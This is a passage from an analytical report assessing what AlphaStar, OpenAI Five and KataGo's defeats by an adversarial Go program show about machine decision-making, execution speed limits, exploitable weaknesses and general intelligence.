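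A loss under these limits doesn't show whether the machine made bad decisions, because the handicap could also have caused it. Firoiu and colleagues' delayed program may have lost to Professor Pro because it planned worse than he did, or because it was poor at predicting a few frames ahead. To learn more from losses, researchers can start with severe limits, relax them in steps and let the machine practise at each step. Readers can learn much more from the strictest limits under which it wins half its games than from one result under limits that someone considers fair.

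The argument fails if even one limit stays above the human level. Suppose a professional makes 200 aimed clicks a minute in battle and 75% of them hit the intended target, giving 150 accurate clicks. A machine with perfect precision and a cap of 160 is 20% slower but makes ten more accurate clicks. The cap would have to be 150 or lower to remove that advantage. Even then, the machine could reliably use strong manoeuvres that a human may avoid because one misclick would ruin them.

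A long delay offsets perfect aim only if the machine clicks on a point on the screen, because the target may have moved by the time the click lands. If the machine names its target by an identifier, the order still reaches the right soldier half a second later, wherever the soldier has gone. So a delay can't replace a limit on precision when the machine gives direct commands. It is safer to make some of the machine's clicks miss, as Jaderberg and colleagues did when they discarded some of their programs' successful tags, and to let it practise with those misses.

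A machine held below human level in all these ways would still never tire or lose concentration. The Blade & Soul results show that this can matter, so the human needs breaks and the match also needs limits on continuous action. Given Canaan and colleagues' observation about human contests, it is sensible to add no further limits. If the machine still wins because it keeps choosing well under pressure, it is doing what most people would count as skill in a human player.

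### Limits that encourage varied play

Some people who follow these matches would set limits less to match human ability than to force the machine to use many strategies, so that its games are worth studying. A single long delay, of perhaps 400 to 500 milliseconds, might be enough. The machine would gain less from reacting quickly in battle and more from planning ahead, and researchers wouldn't have to measure every part of human execution.

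DeepMind limited how often AlphaStar could act and how much of the game it could see at once. Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar did worse when they lowered its cap on actions, as one would expect, but also when they raised it. They suggest that, with more actions, the program may have spent its practice refining its control of units instead of learning varied strategies. If so, a tighter cap can make a program stronger as well as making the contest fairer.

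It is hard to decide which strategies are worth encouraging. Human players also look for rules they can exploit, and some techniques that people now admire began as bugs. Researchers who keep changing the limits whenever the machine finds a plan they consider dull are partly choosing its strategy for it. If limits are chosen for variety, a win also doesn't show that the machine made better decisions than its human opponent, unless those limits also keep its speed, precision and view below human level.

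Pausing the game while the machine thinks makes its reaction time irrelevant. *GameWorld* (2026), a set of tests for general-purpose models, uses pauses to measure the quality of decisions separately from their speed, and warns against comparing the scores with those from games that keep running. In a match against a person, pausing only for the machine would give it unlimited time to think. If both sides could pause, the contest would be closer to chess and would no longer test whether either player can decide in time.

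## AlphaStar's StarCraft II results judged step by step

In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals when it could see the whole map and had only loose limits on its speed. In 2019 it played ranked games online, where it had to view the map through a camera and had a tighter limit on its actions. The 2019 results are less spectacular but better evidence that it made good decisions.

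### Learning from people, then from a league

For the 2019 version of AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict each player's next action in 971,000 recorded human games. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The resulting program, AlphaStar Supervised, was trained only to imitate players, but it reached an average rating of 3,699 in online games, above 84% of ranked players.

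Copies of the network then played one another in a league and learned by reinforcement, which makes an action more likely if it tends to lead to wins. The main agents tried to beat everyone, while the exploiters looked for weaknesses. A main agent spent half its games on earlier members of the league, and met each of them with a probability proportional to

(1 − *w*)^*p*

where *w* is the agent's win rate against that opponent and *p* is a positive constant. If *p* is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so the harder opponent comes up 25 times as often. Without this kind of practice, an agent can forget how to beat strategies it hasn't met for a while.

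Training in the league still relied on human games. It penalized agents for departing from what the supervised program would have done, and sometimes rewarded them for following the build order of a human game. In small-scale tests, an agent that only started from the supervised network reached 1,020 on an internal scale. The penalty raised this to 1,400, and the reward raised it to 1,540. Many of AlphaStar's plans were therefore human plans that it had practised far more than any human could.

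The version that played in December 2018 learned in much the same way, but for only 14 days and only in games of Protoss against Protoss. According to Choi and the rest of the AlphaStar team, each agent had played up to 200 years of game time.

### Ten wins over two professionals

On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, a professional who plays as TLO, by five games to none. TLO normally played Zerg but used Protoss for this match. A week later the program beat Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa, by the same score. MaNa was a Protoss specialist, among the ten strongest in the world. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019, when MaNa won one more game, played live, against a new version that had to use the game's camera.

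If two players are equally good, a given player has about a 3% chance of winning all five games, so the series against MaNa is fairly good evidence that AlphaStar was stronger under those conditions. But the conditions favoured the program. All the games were played on one map, which it had practised on. Each game was also against a different agent from the league, so a player who spotted one agent's bad habit could not count on it in the next game. The series against TLO is even weaker evidence, because he was not playing his usual race.

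DeepMind limited AlphaStar's actions over four windows of time, using figures based on human play:

| Window | Cap as a rate per minute | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

Even the shortest of these windows allowed bursts of rapid actions. StarCraft II advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds, so a program that gave one order per step could use its 50 actions in a little over two seconds. The caps also counted aimed attacks the same as repeated key presses.

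AlphaStar's reaction delay averaged 350 milliseconds, slower than a person's. However, about 250 milliseconds of this was a wait that the program itself set before its next observation of the game. If something happened just before an observation, the program could respond in about 100 milliseconds. It also received data on every visible unit on the map at once, without having to move a camera.

Choi and the AlphaStar team concluded that the program had won through better decisions, not faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map. They noted that it averaged about 280 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. A version with a camera did almost as well on their internal leaderboard. Five days after the announcement, they clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster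 than either player's.

### Why the averages misled

Korzekwa checked the recordings to see when each side was fast. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa averaged 270. Their highest rates over five seconds were 495 and 615, respectively. MaNa's higher peak came from idle switching in the opening, while AlphaStar's came during the battle that probably decided the game.

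A match average hides this because fighting takes up so little of the match. Suppose a program makes 160 actions a minute for nine and a half minutes and 500 a minute during 30 seconds of fighting. Its average is 177. A human who makes 270 a minute throughout has an average about 50% higher, even though the program is nearly twice as fast in the fight. Korzekwa also added pointless actions to his own play, which raised his average from 50 to 130, and he did about as well as before.

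Korzekwa took about ten peaks in actions per minute from each of AlphaStar's five games against MaNa and from each of 15 games between professionals. He watched the recordings to see whether the player was fighting at the time. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat, but their peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350. A few were higher, but these seemed to include orders for the economy or production. He wasn't confident that any human had exceeded 400 to 450 on combat alone.

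AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and on six occasions it kept up more than 500 for longer than five seconds. In every game it won against MaNa, its peak was about 500 or higher, whereas one professional won his game with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar's actions were also perfectly accurate, with none of the redundant clicks that inflate human figures.

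Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thinks many critics were too sure of this. He is not an expert player, and he judged by eye whether players were fighting. He chose the professionals partly on the advice of Reddit users. His software sometimes mistimed events by a few seconds, which matters because the periods last only five seconds. These problems could shift the human range somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 350 and 500.

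It is harder to show that AlphaStar's speed caused its wins. The caps let it make up to 600 actions a minute over five seconds, so its peaks of 500 don't show that it needed that speed to win. DeepMind would have had to repeat the match with a lower cap to find out. The best additional evidence comes from MaNa, who said afterwards that the games had contained few crucial decisions and that AlphaStar had won because of its mechanics. When the two armies were about the same size, AlphaStar won the fight.

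In one game MaNa had built Immortals, which normally beat the Stalkers that made up most of AlphaStar's army. AlphaStar split its Stalkers into groups, attacked from several sides at once and won. A human who made the same strategic decision would probably lose, because nobody can control that many groups so precisely through one screen.

Korzekwa also ran an informal survey about the match and got 20 usable responses. Respondents considered AlphaStar's peak speed and not having to move a camera the most important of 12 factors. On average, they rated their own knowledge of StarCraft II and of AI at slightly under 5 out of 10, so the survey mainly records what interested onlookers believed.

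### Tighter limits and blind games

For the 2019 version, DeepMind cut the cap to 22 actions in any five seconds. If DeepMind counted actions the same way as before, the new cap was less than half the old five-second limit, but only 12% below the old limit for a minute (264 actions instead of 300). Choi and the AlphaStar team explain that one of these actions could include selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game's counter may record as three actions. Moving the camera also used up an action.

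With the camera, AlphaStar saw only the type, owner and position of enemy units that were outside the camera's view but visible to its own units. In tests, supervised agents beat the game's built-in "elite" bot in 96% of games without the camera and 87% with it. But the camera was less restrictive than a human's screen, because AlphaStar could still select its own units anywhere on the map. The program also received some facts that a person has to remember or infer, including how long each visible unit's weapon needed to reload, which is useful for kiting.

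AlphaStar looked at the game only every 370 milliseconds on average, so it would take at least 185 milliseconds on average to see an unexpected event. It then needed another 110 milliseconds to respond, making the average delay about 300 milliseconds or more. That is slow for a professional, but as in December, some of its reactions were much faster than this average.

AlphaStar then played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which chose its opponents. These players had agreed to take part in the experiment but didn't know which of their opponents was the program. The final agents played 30 games with each race on four maps.

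| AlphaStar's race | Games won | Rating (MMR) | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

With only thirty games, each of these ratings has a standard error of roughly 130 to 150 points under the StarCraft II rating formula, so the order of the three races is uncertain. The main result is more certain, because the Zerg agent would still be above 99.5% of the ranked players even if its true rating was 300 points lower, at about 5,535.

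AlphaStar was not the best player, though. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* says below its headline that the program beat "all but the very best humans". Of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server, around 60 were above the Protoss agent and more than 200 were above the Zerg agent. When Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method on TLO's recent games, they got a rating of 6,334. At that rating, AlphaStar's Protoss agent would be expected to win about 46% of games against TLO.

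### Was the 2019 version still faster?

Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar's peak speeds were well below those of humans. Their figures for effective actions per minute support this but also show that AlphaStar was slightly faster on average. Each cell of this table gives AlphaStar's figure first and the human figure second.

| Race | Average EPM | Exceeded 0.1% of the time | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
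| Terran | 183 / 174 | 487 / 671 | 571 / 873 |
| Protoss | 187 / 165 | 503 / 739 | 587 / 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 / 205 | 655 / 1,259 | 823 / 4,166 |

The human maximum of 4,166 is about 69 commands a second, which nobody can do with separate key presses. The player was probably holding down a key, since Korzekwa notes that a suitably adjusted keyboard can repeat a key more than 100 times a second. When a Zerg player holds down the key for a new unit, each repeat can order another unit, so the repeats may well count as effective actions. The human peaks in the table are therefore weak evidence of how fast people can aim in battle.

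Korzekwa's look at online games that players believed they had played against AlphaStar is more informative. He found peaks of no more than 380 actions per minute, all outside combat. He studied these games less closely than the MaNa match, but they suggest that the new cap had brought AlphaStar's fighting speed close to the human range.

*Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) gives the most detailed criticism of the new limits, drawing on recordings of the 90 final games. In the Protoss agent's games, Liu found that AlphaStar averaged 182 effective actions per minute and its opponents 154, although the opponents made more actions per minute in total. At one moment, a human was making 461 actions per minute, 48 of them effective, while AlphaStar was making 221, all of them effective.

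Liu also estimates that AlphaStar made 58% more effective actions, excluding camera moves. This is probably too high. Liu multiplies each side's EPM by the share of its actions that were not camera moves, but according to the AlphaStar team, the game's APM counter already excludes camera moves. If EPM excludes them too, Liu has subtracted them twice, and AlphaStar's advantage was 18%, the difference between 154 and 182 EPM.

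Liu's point about precision is stronger. In one game a group of Zerglings, small and fast melee units, attacked AlphaStar's workers. A human would normally have moved all the workers away. AlphaStar used them to fight back, pulled each injured worker out of the crowd and lost none. The units were so close together that a person would have struggled to click on the right one, so the decision to fight was good only because AlphaStar could aim perfectly.

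TLO thought that AlphaStar's control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve, and that the match conditions felt very fair. He noticed that, when limited to a camera view, it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places. His opinion is valuable because he had played both versions, but he wasn't independent, because he had advised DeepMind on the limits and co-written the paper.

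The supervised program never misclicked either, and Vinyals and colleagues report that the 22-action cap made no difference to its results. But its average rating was 3,699, while the final agents averaged about 6,050, so perfect aim wasn't enough to reach Grandmaster, the highest rank. The agents gained the other 2,350 points or so through league training, which improved both their unit control and their planning. The ratings don't show how much each contributed.

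### What happened when the cap changed

Vinyals and colleagues also tested AlphaStar under seven different caps. They rated each agent's strength on an internal scale where a program that never acts scores zero.

| Cap compared with the normal one | Actions per 5 seconds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
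| No cap | Unlimited | 1,392 |

Vinyals and colleagues' summary, that fewer actions make AlphaStar substantially weaker, holds only for the severe cuts. Halving the cap lowered its rating by only four points, which is too little to matter. Their formula for the expected score on this scale is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is again the difference in rating. It gives the agent with a quarter of the normal actions an expected score of about 42% against the normal one, and the agent with a tenth about 27%.

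The agent with a tenth of the normal action cap could make only about 26 actions a minute, but its rating was more than 500 points above that of the elite bot, which plays at about the level of a human in the Gold league. An agent this slow has to choose each action carefully, so its results are some of the best evidence that AlphaStar had learned more than fast control.

The ratings at higher caps are more surprising. Doubling the cap lowered the agent's rating by 129 points, and removing the cap lowered it by 148. If speed were all that mattered, the uncapped agent should have been the strongest. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the extra actions left the agent with less practice at varied strategies, which fits the ratings, but they didn't test this separately.

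These results come from a simplified setup in which the agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, without exploiters in their league. They trained for 10 billion steps, or a little over two days at the speed Vinyals and colleagues report, while the final agents trained for 44 days. An uncapped agent might need longer to learn to use the extra actions, and could become the strongest with full training.

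The opponents in these tests were also other AlphaStar agents. Great speed might help an agent much more against people than against programs with perfect aim. The December version had a cap of 50 actions in five seconds, close to the 200% row, but this table can't show whether its extra speed helped it beat MaNa. The test shows that AlphaStar didn't depend on using all the actions its cap allowed. It didn't measure how much AlphaStar depended on never misclicking, because Vinyals and colleagues didn't make any of the agents less accurate.

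### Weaknesses that people found

In the live game in January 2019, MaNa repeatedly sent a flying transport carrying Immortals to the edge of AlphaStar's base. The transport moved out of reach whenever AlphaStar's army came to stop the attack, then returned once the army left. AlphaStar kept moving its whole army back and forth, where a human professional would have left a few suitable units behind to defend. MaNa used the time to build a stronger army and won.

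Korzekwa considers three explanations for this loss: the agent struggled with the camera, it needed more training, or all the agents had weaknesses that MaNa had only now discovered. He thinks the first two were the main reasons. The live version had trained for only seven days, about as long as the agents that played TLO, which lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa. One game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the online games of 2019 showed that some weaknesses of the third kind survived longer training.

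Korzekwa describes suspected AlphaStar accounts that trapped themselves behind their own buildings, crowded their armies into dangerous passages and stuck with plans that weren't working. Some of these games probably involved earlier, weaker versions, but Liu found similar problems in the final agents. In one game, a human used Lurkers, which are invisible when they attack. AlphaStar needed a unit that could detect them and could have built one, but instead its army advanced and retreated for minutes while the Lurkers kept shooting.

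In another game, an opponent varied a common early trick in which a player secretly builds gun emplacements next to the enemy's base. AlphaStar had learned to defend against the usual version, but this opponent put the gun in a narrow space between two other buildings. AlphaStar's workers split up and failed to destroy it in time. Liu also reports that the Zerg agent followed the same basic plan in 93% of its games, which would make it easy for a regular opponent to prepare.

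Liu takes these failures as a sign that AlphaStar cannot reason from the rules. A person who knows that Lurkers are invisible and that detectors reveal invisible units can work out what to do without having seen the situation before. Liu's examples are consistent with this explanation, but also with a program that can reason in some situations and not others. People make bad decisions too, though a Grandmaster would rarely repeat such an obvious one for several minutes.

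In small-scale tests, adding exploiters to the league raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* describes a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug the gap in a defensive wall. Vinyals attributed this largely to the exploiters, which attacked whenever a wall was imperfect. But training against exploiters prepares an agent only for the tricks they find.

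The online ratings don't show how serious the remaining weaknesses were. Most opponents had no chance to study AlphaStar's habits, and for the final games DeepMind used several accounts to make the program harder to identify. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that blind games don't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar "under repeated play". MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. A long match against the same agent would have shown whether he could exploit them.

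### Playing from the screen alone

AlphaStar didn't meet the 2016 survey's standard, because it worked from lists of units instead of video of the screen, and its ratings were below those of the best players.

Liu uses a simple task to explain why the lists make such a difference. The agent has to build workers and one type of building at the start of a game. An agent that uses lists can name a worker and a place to build in a single action, with about 17 million possibilities. An agent that uses the screen has to move the camera, click on the worker and then click on the place. Each step has 327,680 possibilities, so there are about 3.5 × 10^16 possible sequences, two billion times as many. In Liu's experiments, the agent with lists improved quickly while the agent with the screen learned almost nothing.

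Later agents up to 2021 didn't meet the standard either. SCC, a program that beat professional players in June 2020, also received game data as lists. Liu estimates that it made about 295 effective actions a minute and infers from videos that it had no camera restriction. TStarBot-X, whose code is public, used some handwritten rules and was weaker than SCC. The median respondent in Korzekwa's informal survey expected that within two years, or by early 2021, a program would be clearly better than the best humans while using only the screen and playing at human speed, but no program achieved this in that time.

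Liu's comparison ends in 2021, so it doesn't show whether any StarCraft II agent has met the standard since. Liu guessed that a harder version, with no human games to learn from and deliberately imperfect aim, might take decades. Liu based that guess on the methods of the time, so it is a poor guide to what newer methods can do.

### Verdicts on the three claims

AlphaStar's results support the claim about winning. In 2019 it could play any of the three races and beat nearly all ranked players who had not prepared for it. The December series shows that it could also beat a top professional under rules that favored it. Neither result shows that it could win a long match against a top professional who was allowed to study it.

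Whether AlphaStar made better decisions than human players depends on which players it is compared with. Its wins over MaNa don't show that it made better decisions than he did, because it was faster in battle, never misclicked and saw the whole map. In 2019 its speed was roughly human, and in the small-scale tests it played just as well with half as many actions, so its decisions were probably better than those of most ranked players. It is uncertain whether they were as good as a typical Grandmaster's, because AlphaStar still had perfect aim and a slightly higher average EPM, and it made some mistakes that much weaker players would avoid.

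AlphaStar's wins are weak evidence of progress towards general intelligence. Each agent got roughly 1,100 years of practice in 44 days of training, given that it processed about 50,000 steps a second, used each step twice, and each step covered about 370 milliseconds of play. The agents also began by learning from human games, and each could play only one race. DeepMind once accidentally ran the earlier agents on unfamiliar maps, and they played less well but still decently, which shows some ability to generalise within the same game.

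Vinyals and colleagues claim that their training methods are general enough to use on other problems, which may be true even if AlphaStar itself can only play StarCraft II. They admit that the methods need many human examples, and that they used their own knowledge of the game to choose which features of human strategies to reward.

Korzekwa says AlphaStar's success means either that AI can plan far ahead, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or that a task that seemed to require these abilities doesn't require them at a high level. AlphaStar's steady improvement in the league suggests that it had some of these abilities. But it reached Grandmaster while making mistakes like the one against the Lurkers, so a player can evidently reach that rank without reliably changing a plan that has stopped working.

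## Testing for weaknesses and transfer after a win

A match against a champion usually consists of a few games against someone who has never played the program. AlphaStar won such a match 5–0 against MaNa, but players who faced it later found mistakes it kept repeating. A win rate can hide such a weakness because it is an average over whoever plays. Suppose a program loses every game to players who know a certain trick and beats everyone else. If 1% of opponents know the trick, the program wins 99% of its games, but it might win hardly any once somebody publishes the trick.

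Exploitable weaknesses are less of a worry with human champions, who notice when they have fallen for a trick and are harder to catch again. Most game programs have stopped learning by the time of the match. Canaan and colleagues also point out that people would expect the world's best Go player to be able to cope with a different board size or lose on purpose, but a program may be unable to do either.

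After a win, researchers should therefore run further tests:

- Let people play the same version of the program many times, give them its recorded games, and reward any win they can repeat.
- Train a second program solely to beat the first.
- Start games from unusual positions, or let opponents choose the program's opening.
- Change a rule or a map, and measure how much worse the program plays and how much practice it needs to recover.
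- Give the program a different game, and compare its progress with that of an untrained copy.

Strong human players should face the same changes where possible, because they also play worse on an unfamiliar map. The exploit tests mostly help show whether the machine makes better decisions, while the last two tests mostly help show whether it has general intelligence.

### OpenAI Five against professionals

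Dota 2 is a real-time game for two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, chosen before the game from a pool that held 117 when OpenAI's program played. The teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Streams of weak soldiers called creeps march out of each base, and players kill them for gold to buy equipment that makes their heroes stronger. As in StarCraft, a fog of war hides much of the map. A game lasts about 45 minutes and ends when one team destroys the main building in the other's base.

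In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat Danylo Ishutin, a leading professional known as Dendi, in a restricted version of *Dota 2* with one hero on each side. After two rounds he declined to play a third, according to Dice's *OpenAI Bot Conquers Humans at 'Dota 2'* (2017). OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had known clever strategies could exploit this program, a weakness nobody could have learned about from the games against Dendi.

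OpenAI Five, the program for the full team game, learned by playing against itself. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list its main matches against strong players:

| Date | Opponents | Won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four with professional experience | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 |
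| October 2018 to February 2019 | Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance | 10–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

After Five won two games on 5 August, the audience tested it in the third by deliberately choosing a bad combination of heroes for it, and Five lost (OpenAI, 2018). But a bad combination can't explain every loss that month, because Five had drafted its own heroes when it lost to Team Secret.

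The two losses later in August are harder to interpret because several conditions had changed. Five faced better players, and a third party had chosen the heroes. OpenAI had also dropped a rule that gave every hero an invulnerable courier. The healing items these couriers delivered had let Five attack almost continuously, and Five had trained under the normal courier rule for only six days. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says this change did not cause the losses, but OpenAI would have had to replay the games under the old rule to be sure.

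Five beat OG 2–0, but a team would beat an equal opponent by that score a quarter of the time. Although OG were the reigning champions, Irpan (2019) points out that one ranking then placed them about 11th in the world. He didn't think this mattered much, since Five had beaten other professional teams. He was right to look at the longer record, because Five won its last 12 listed games against professionals, and an equal team would do that about once in 4,000 attempts.

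### Four days against the internet

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against Five online, partly to find out whether people could exploit it. Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Berner and colleagues count the 3,140 games that humans abandoned among Five's 7,215 wins. Excluding those games makes little difference, since Five won 4,075 of the rest and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%.

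Five's losses matter more than its average result. Only 29 teams beat it, but Canaan and colleagues report that one team won ten games in a row. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains that OpenAI had switched off Five's learning, so teams could keep using whatever had worked. Even a team as strong as Five would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten particular games in a row. The winning team had probably found a way of playing that Five handled badly.

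Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had catalogued Five's weaknesses but found none of the easy exploits that work on hand-written bots (quoted in PC Games Insider). His claim is compatible with the ten wins, because a plan can work reliably for one skilled team and be too difficult for most others. Four days is also a short time to look for weaknesses. People used the Go program KataGo for about three years before anyone reported its most serious one.

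### How fast Five reacted

At every step, Five received about 16,000 values describing the game, so it didn't have to look at a screen. Engineers had also written scripts that bought its equipment, chose which abilities to improve and controlled the courier.

Mike Cook criticized both the spell interrupts in the 2018 games and the way Five's heroes combined their powerful abilities, which looked impossible for people too. Five may have managed these combinations partly because five copies of one network controlled the heroes using almost identical information, while human teammates have to talk to each other or guess what the others will do.

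Cook put Five's reaction time at 200 milliseconds, while Berner and colleagues give a range of 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. Dota runs at 30 frames a second. Five received the game in bundles of four frames, then took another four frames to choose an action while the game continued. An unexpected event could happen at any point in a bundle, so Five responded five to eight frames later. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for people in controlled experiments, and say that the differences in interface don't significantly bias the comparison.

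They add that people probably react more slowly than 250 milliseconds during a real game, which weakens their reply to Cook. Five never needed more than 267 milliseconds, so it could interrupt any spell that took longer than that to cast, if a hero with the right ability was in range. Irpan thought the reaction times in the OG match looked more believable. OpenAI could have settled the matter by retraining Five with a longer delay, as DeepMind did with its Capture the Flag programs.

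### Seventeen heroes out of 117

Five could play only 17 of the heroes, and its human opponents had to choose from the same 17. This probably helped Five in the draft, where the teams take turns picking heroes. There are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five from 17 heroes, so OpenAI could use Five to estimate its chance of winning with each pair of teams in advance. The full pool allows about 2 × 10^16 pairs, too many to check, and professionals have years of experience drafting from it. In the first game against OG, Five's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick.

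OpenAI tried to add more heroes before the OG match. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, Five was playing the new ones better than about 95% of human players, but it wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level in time. OpenAI suggested that the network might be too small or that the new heroes needed more practice. Results were more encouraging in an experiment by Berner and colleagues, where programs that trained with 80 heroes improved about 80% as fast as those with 17. However, the experiment covered only early training, when programs are still learning basics that apply to most heroes.

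A commenter on Korzekwa's article about AlphaStar was about 75% confident that programs trained by reinforcement learning would never beat top professionals at Dota with the full range of heroes, even with a hundred times the computing power of the projects of the time, unless the field went through a change as significant as deep learning. OpenAI had already retired Five as a competitor in April 2019. Nobody appears to have tried a similar program against top professionals with the full range of heroes since, so the forecast remains open and the lack of a win is only weak support for it.

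Five got some practice at coping with changed rules because Dota's publisher updates the game regularly. OpenAI moved Five to a new version eight days before the OG match and continued training. Much of what Five had learned still applied, which saved OpenAI months of starting over. But continuing to train the same program may have left it with bad habits. When OpenAI trained a new program from scratch under the final rules, using about a fifth of the computing power, it beat the final version of Five in over 98% of games.

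Five could also play alongside humans, although it had trained only with copies of itself. These are useful signs of flexibility, but they all come from within Dota.

### An amateur-level program that beats a superhuman one

Programs for turn-based games also have exploitable weaknesses, so these difficulties may not come from Dota's speed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. It started by playing randomly against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

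The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker still had stray stones in KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo then got no points for that area, whereas human players would normally have agreed that the stones were lost. This was arguably a technicality. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

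They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and it found a real weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before it lost the whole group.

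| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Original | 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% of 50 |
| After training on ring positions | 32 | 0 of 50 |
| Same, against a retrained attacker | 4,096 | 47% of 400 |
| Same, against a retrained attacker | 100,000 | 17.5% of 40 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Even when it examined 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, it lost most of its games to the attacker. Yet the attacker is so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs beat it. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the attacker. Czarnecki and colleagues had found that such cycles become rarer among strong players, but a weak player can still form one with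 a champion.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have used the method against several other leading Go programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

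In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. By the following May the attacker had almost stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of its games with a slightly different version of the same trick. Researchers have since proposed other defences. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites one that builds the Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network. Any such defence needs to hold up against a new attacker trained specifically to beat it, since KataGo's first defence worked well against the old attacker but not the retrained one.

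### Are chess and Go still the cleaner milestones?

Physical execution doesn't affect who wins at Go, and KataGo clearly makes better decisions than people in ordinary games. But its wins don't show that it understands Go, though many people think they do, because it also loses large groups through mistakes that human players would avoid. Go is a cleaner milestone than StarCraft or Dota only in that it doesn't test execution.

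Turn-based games also give computers an advantage that real-time games don't. Brockman told The Outline that having time to stop and think in chess and Go helps the computer a lot. He was promoting OpenAI's work on Dota, but the point is sound. Extra search made KataGo harder to exploit, and a real-time game would leave no time for an hour of search per move.

The attack was arguably unfair, because no human champion has had to face an opponent who practised against a perfect copy of them. Someone with a frozen copy of Lee Sedol might find his weaknesses as well, so not every exploit proves poor understanding. But this one still points to it, because Pelrine needed only recorded games to learn the trick, and a human champion would surely have seen through it after a loss or two. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they didn't test chess programs.

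### One method or one player

When OpenAI announced Five in June 2018, it hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be highly general. How general they are depends on whether "system" means the training method or the trained program.

There is good evidence that some methods are general. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used similar networks and the same kind of self-play to beat the best programs at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). OpenAI used the same system to train Five and to teach a robot hand to turn a block. But DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each game, so nothing it learned from Go carried over to chess. A person who knows Go and is new to chess already has at least the habit of thinking ahead.

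A general method's success may also depend heavily on the people who apply it. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whose criticism Canaan and colleagues summarise, noted that AlphaZero couldn't learn the rules or the idea of searching ahead, because its designers had supplied both. It also couldn't handle variations of a game without further training. For Five, OpenAI's staff used their knowledge of Dota to choose which events to reward during training, such as collecting gold or killing an enemy hero. In a small experiment without these extra rewards, the program still learned to beat a simple scripted bot, but much more slowly.

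A single trained program that plays many games would be better evidence of general intelligence, but only if it had not been trained on all of them. Otherwise, it could have stored a separate skill for each game, much like Chollet's hypothetical program that looks up every answer. The Arcade Learning Environment offers hundreds of old Atari games, but researchers can train a new program for each one. The General Video Game AI Competition tests programs on unfamiliar games.

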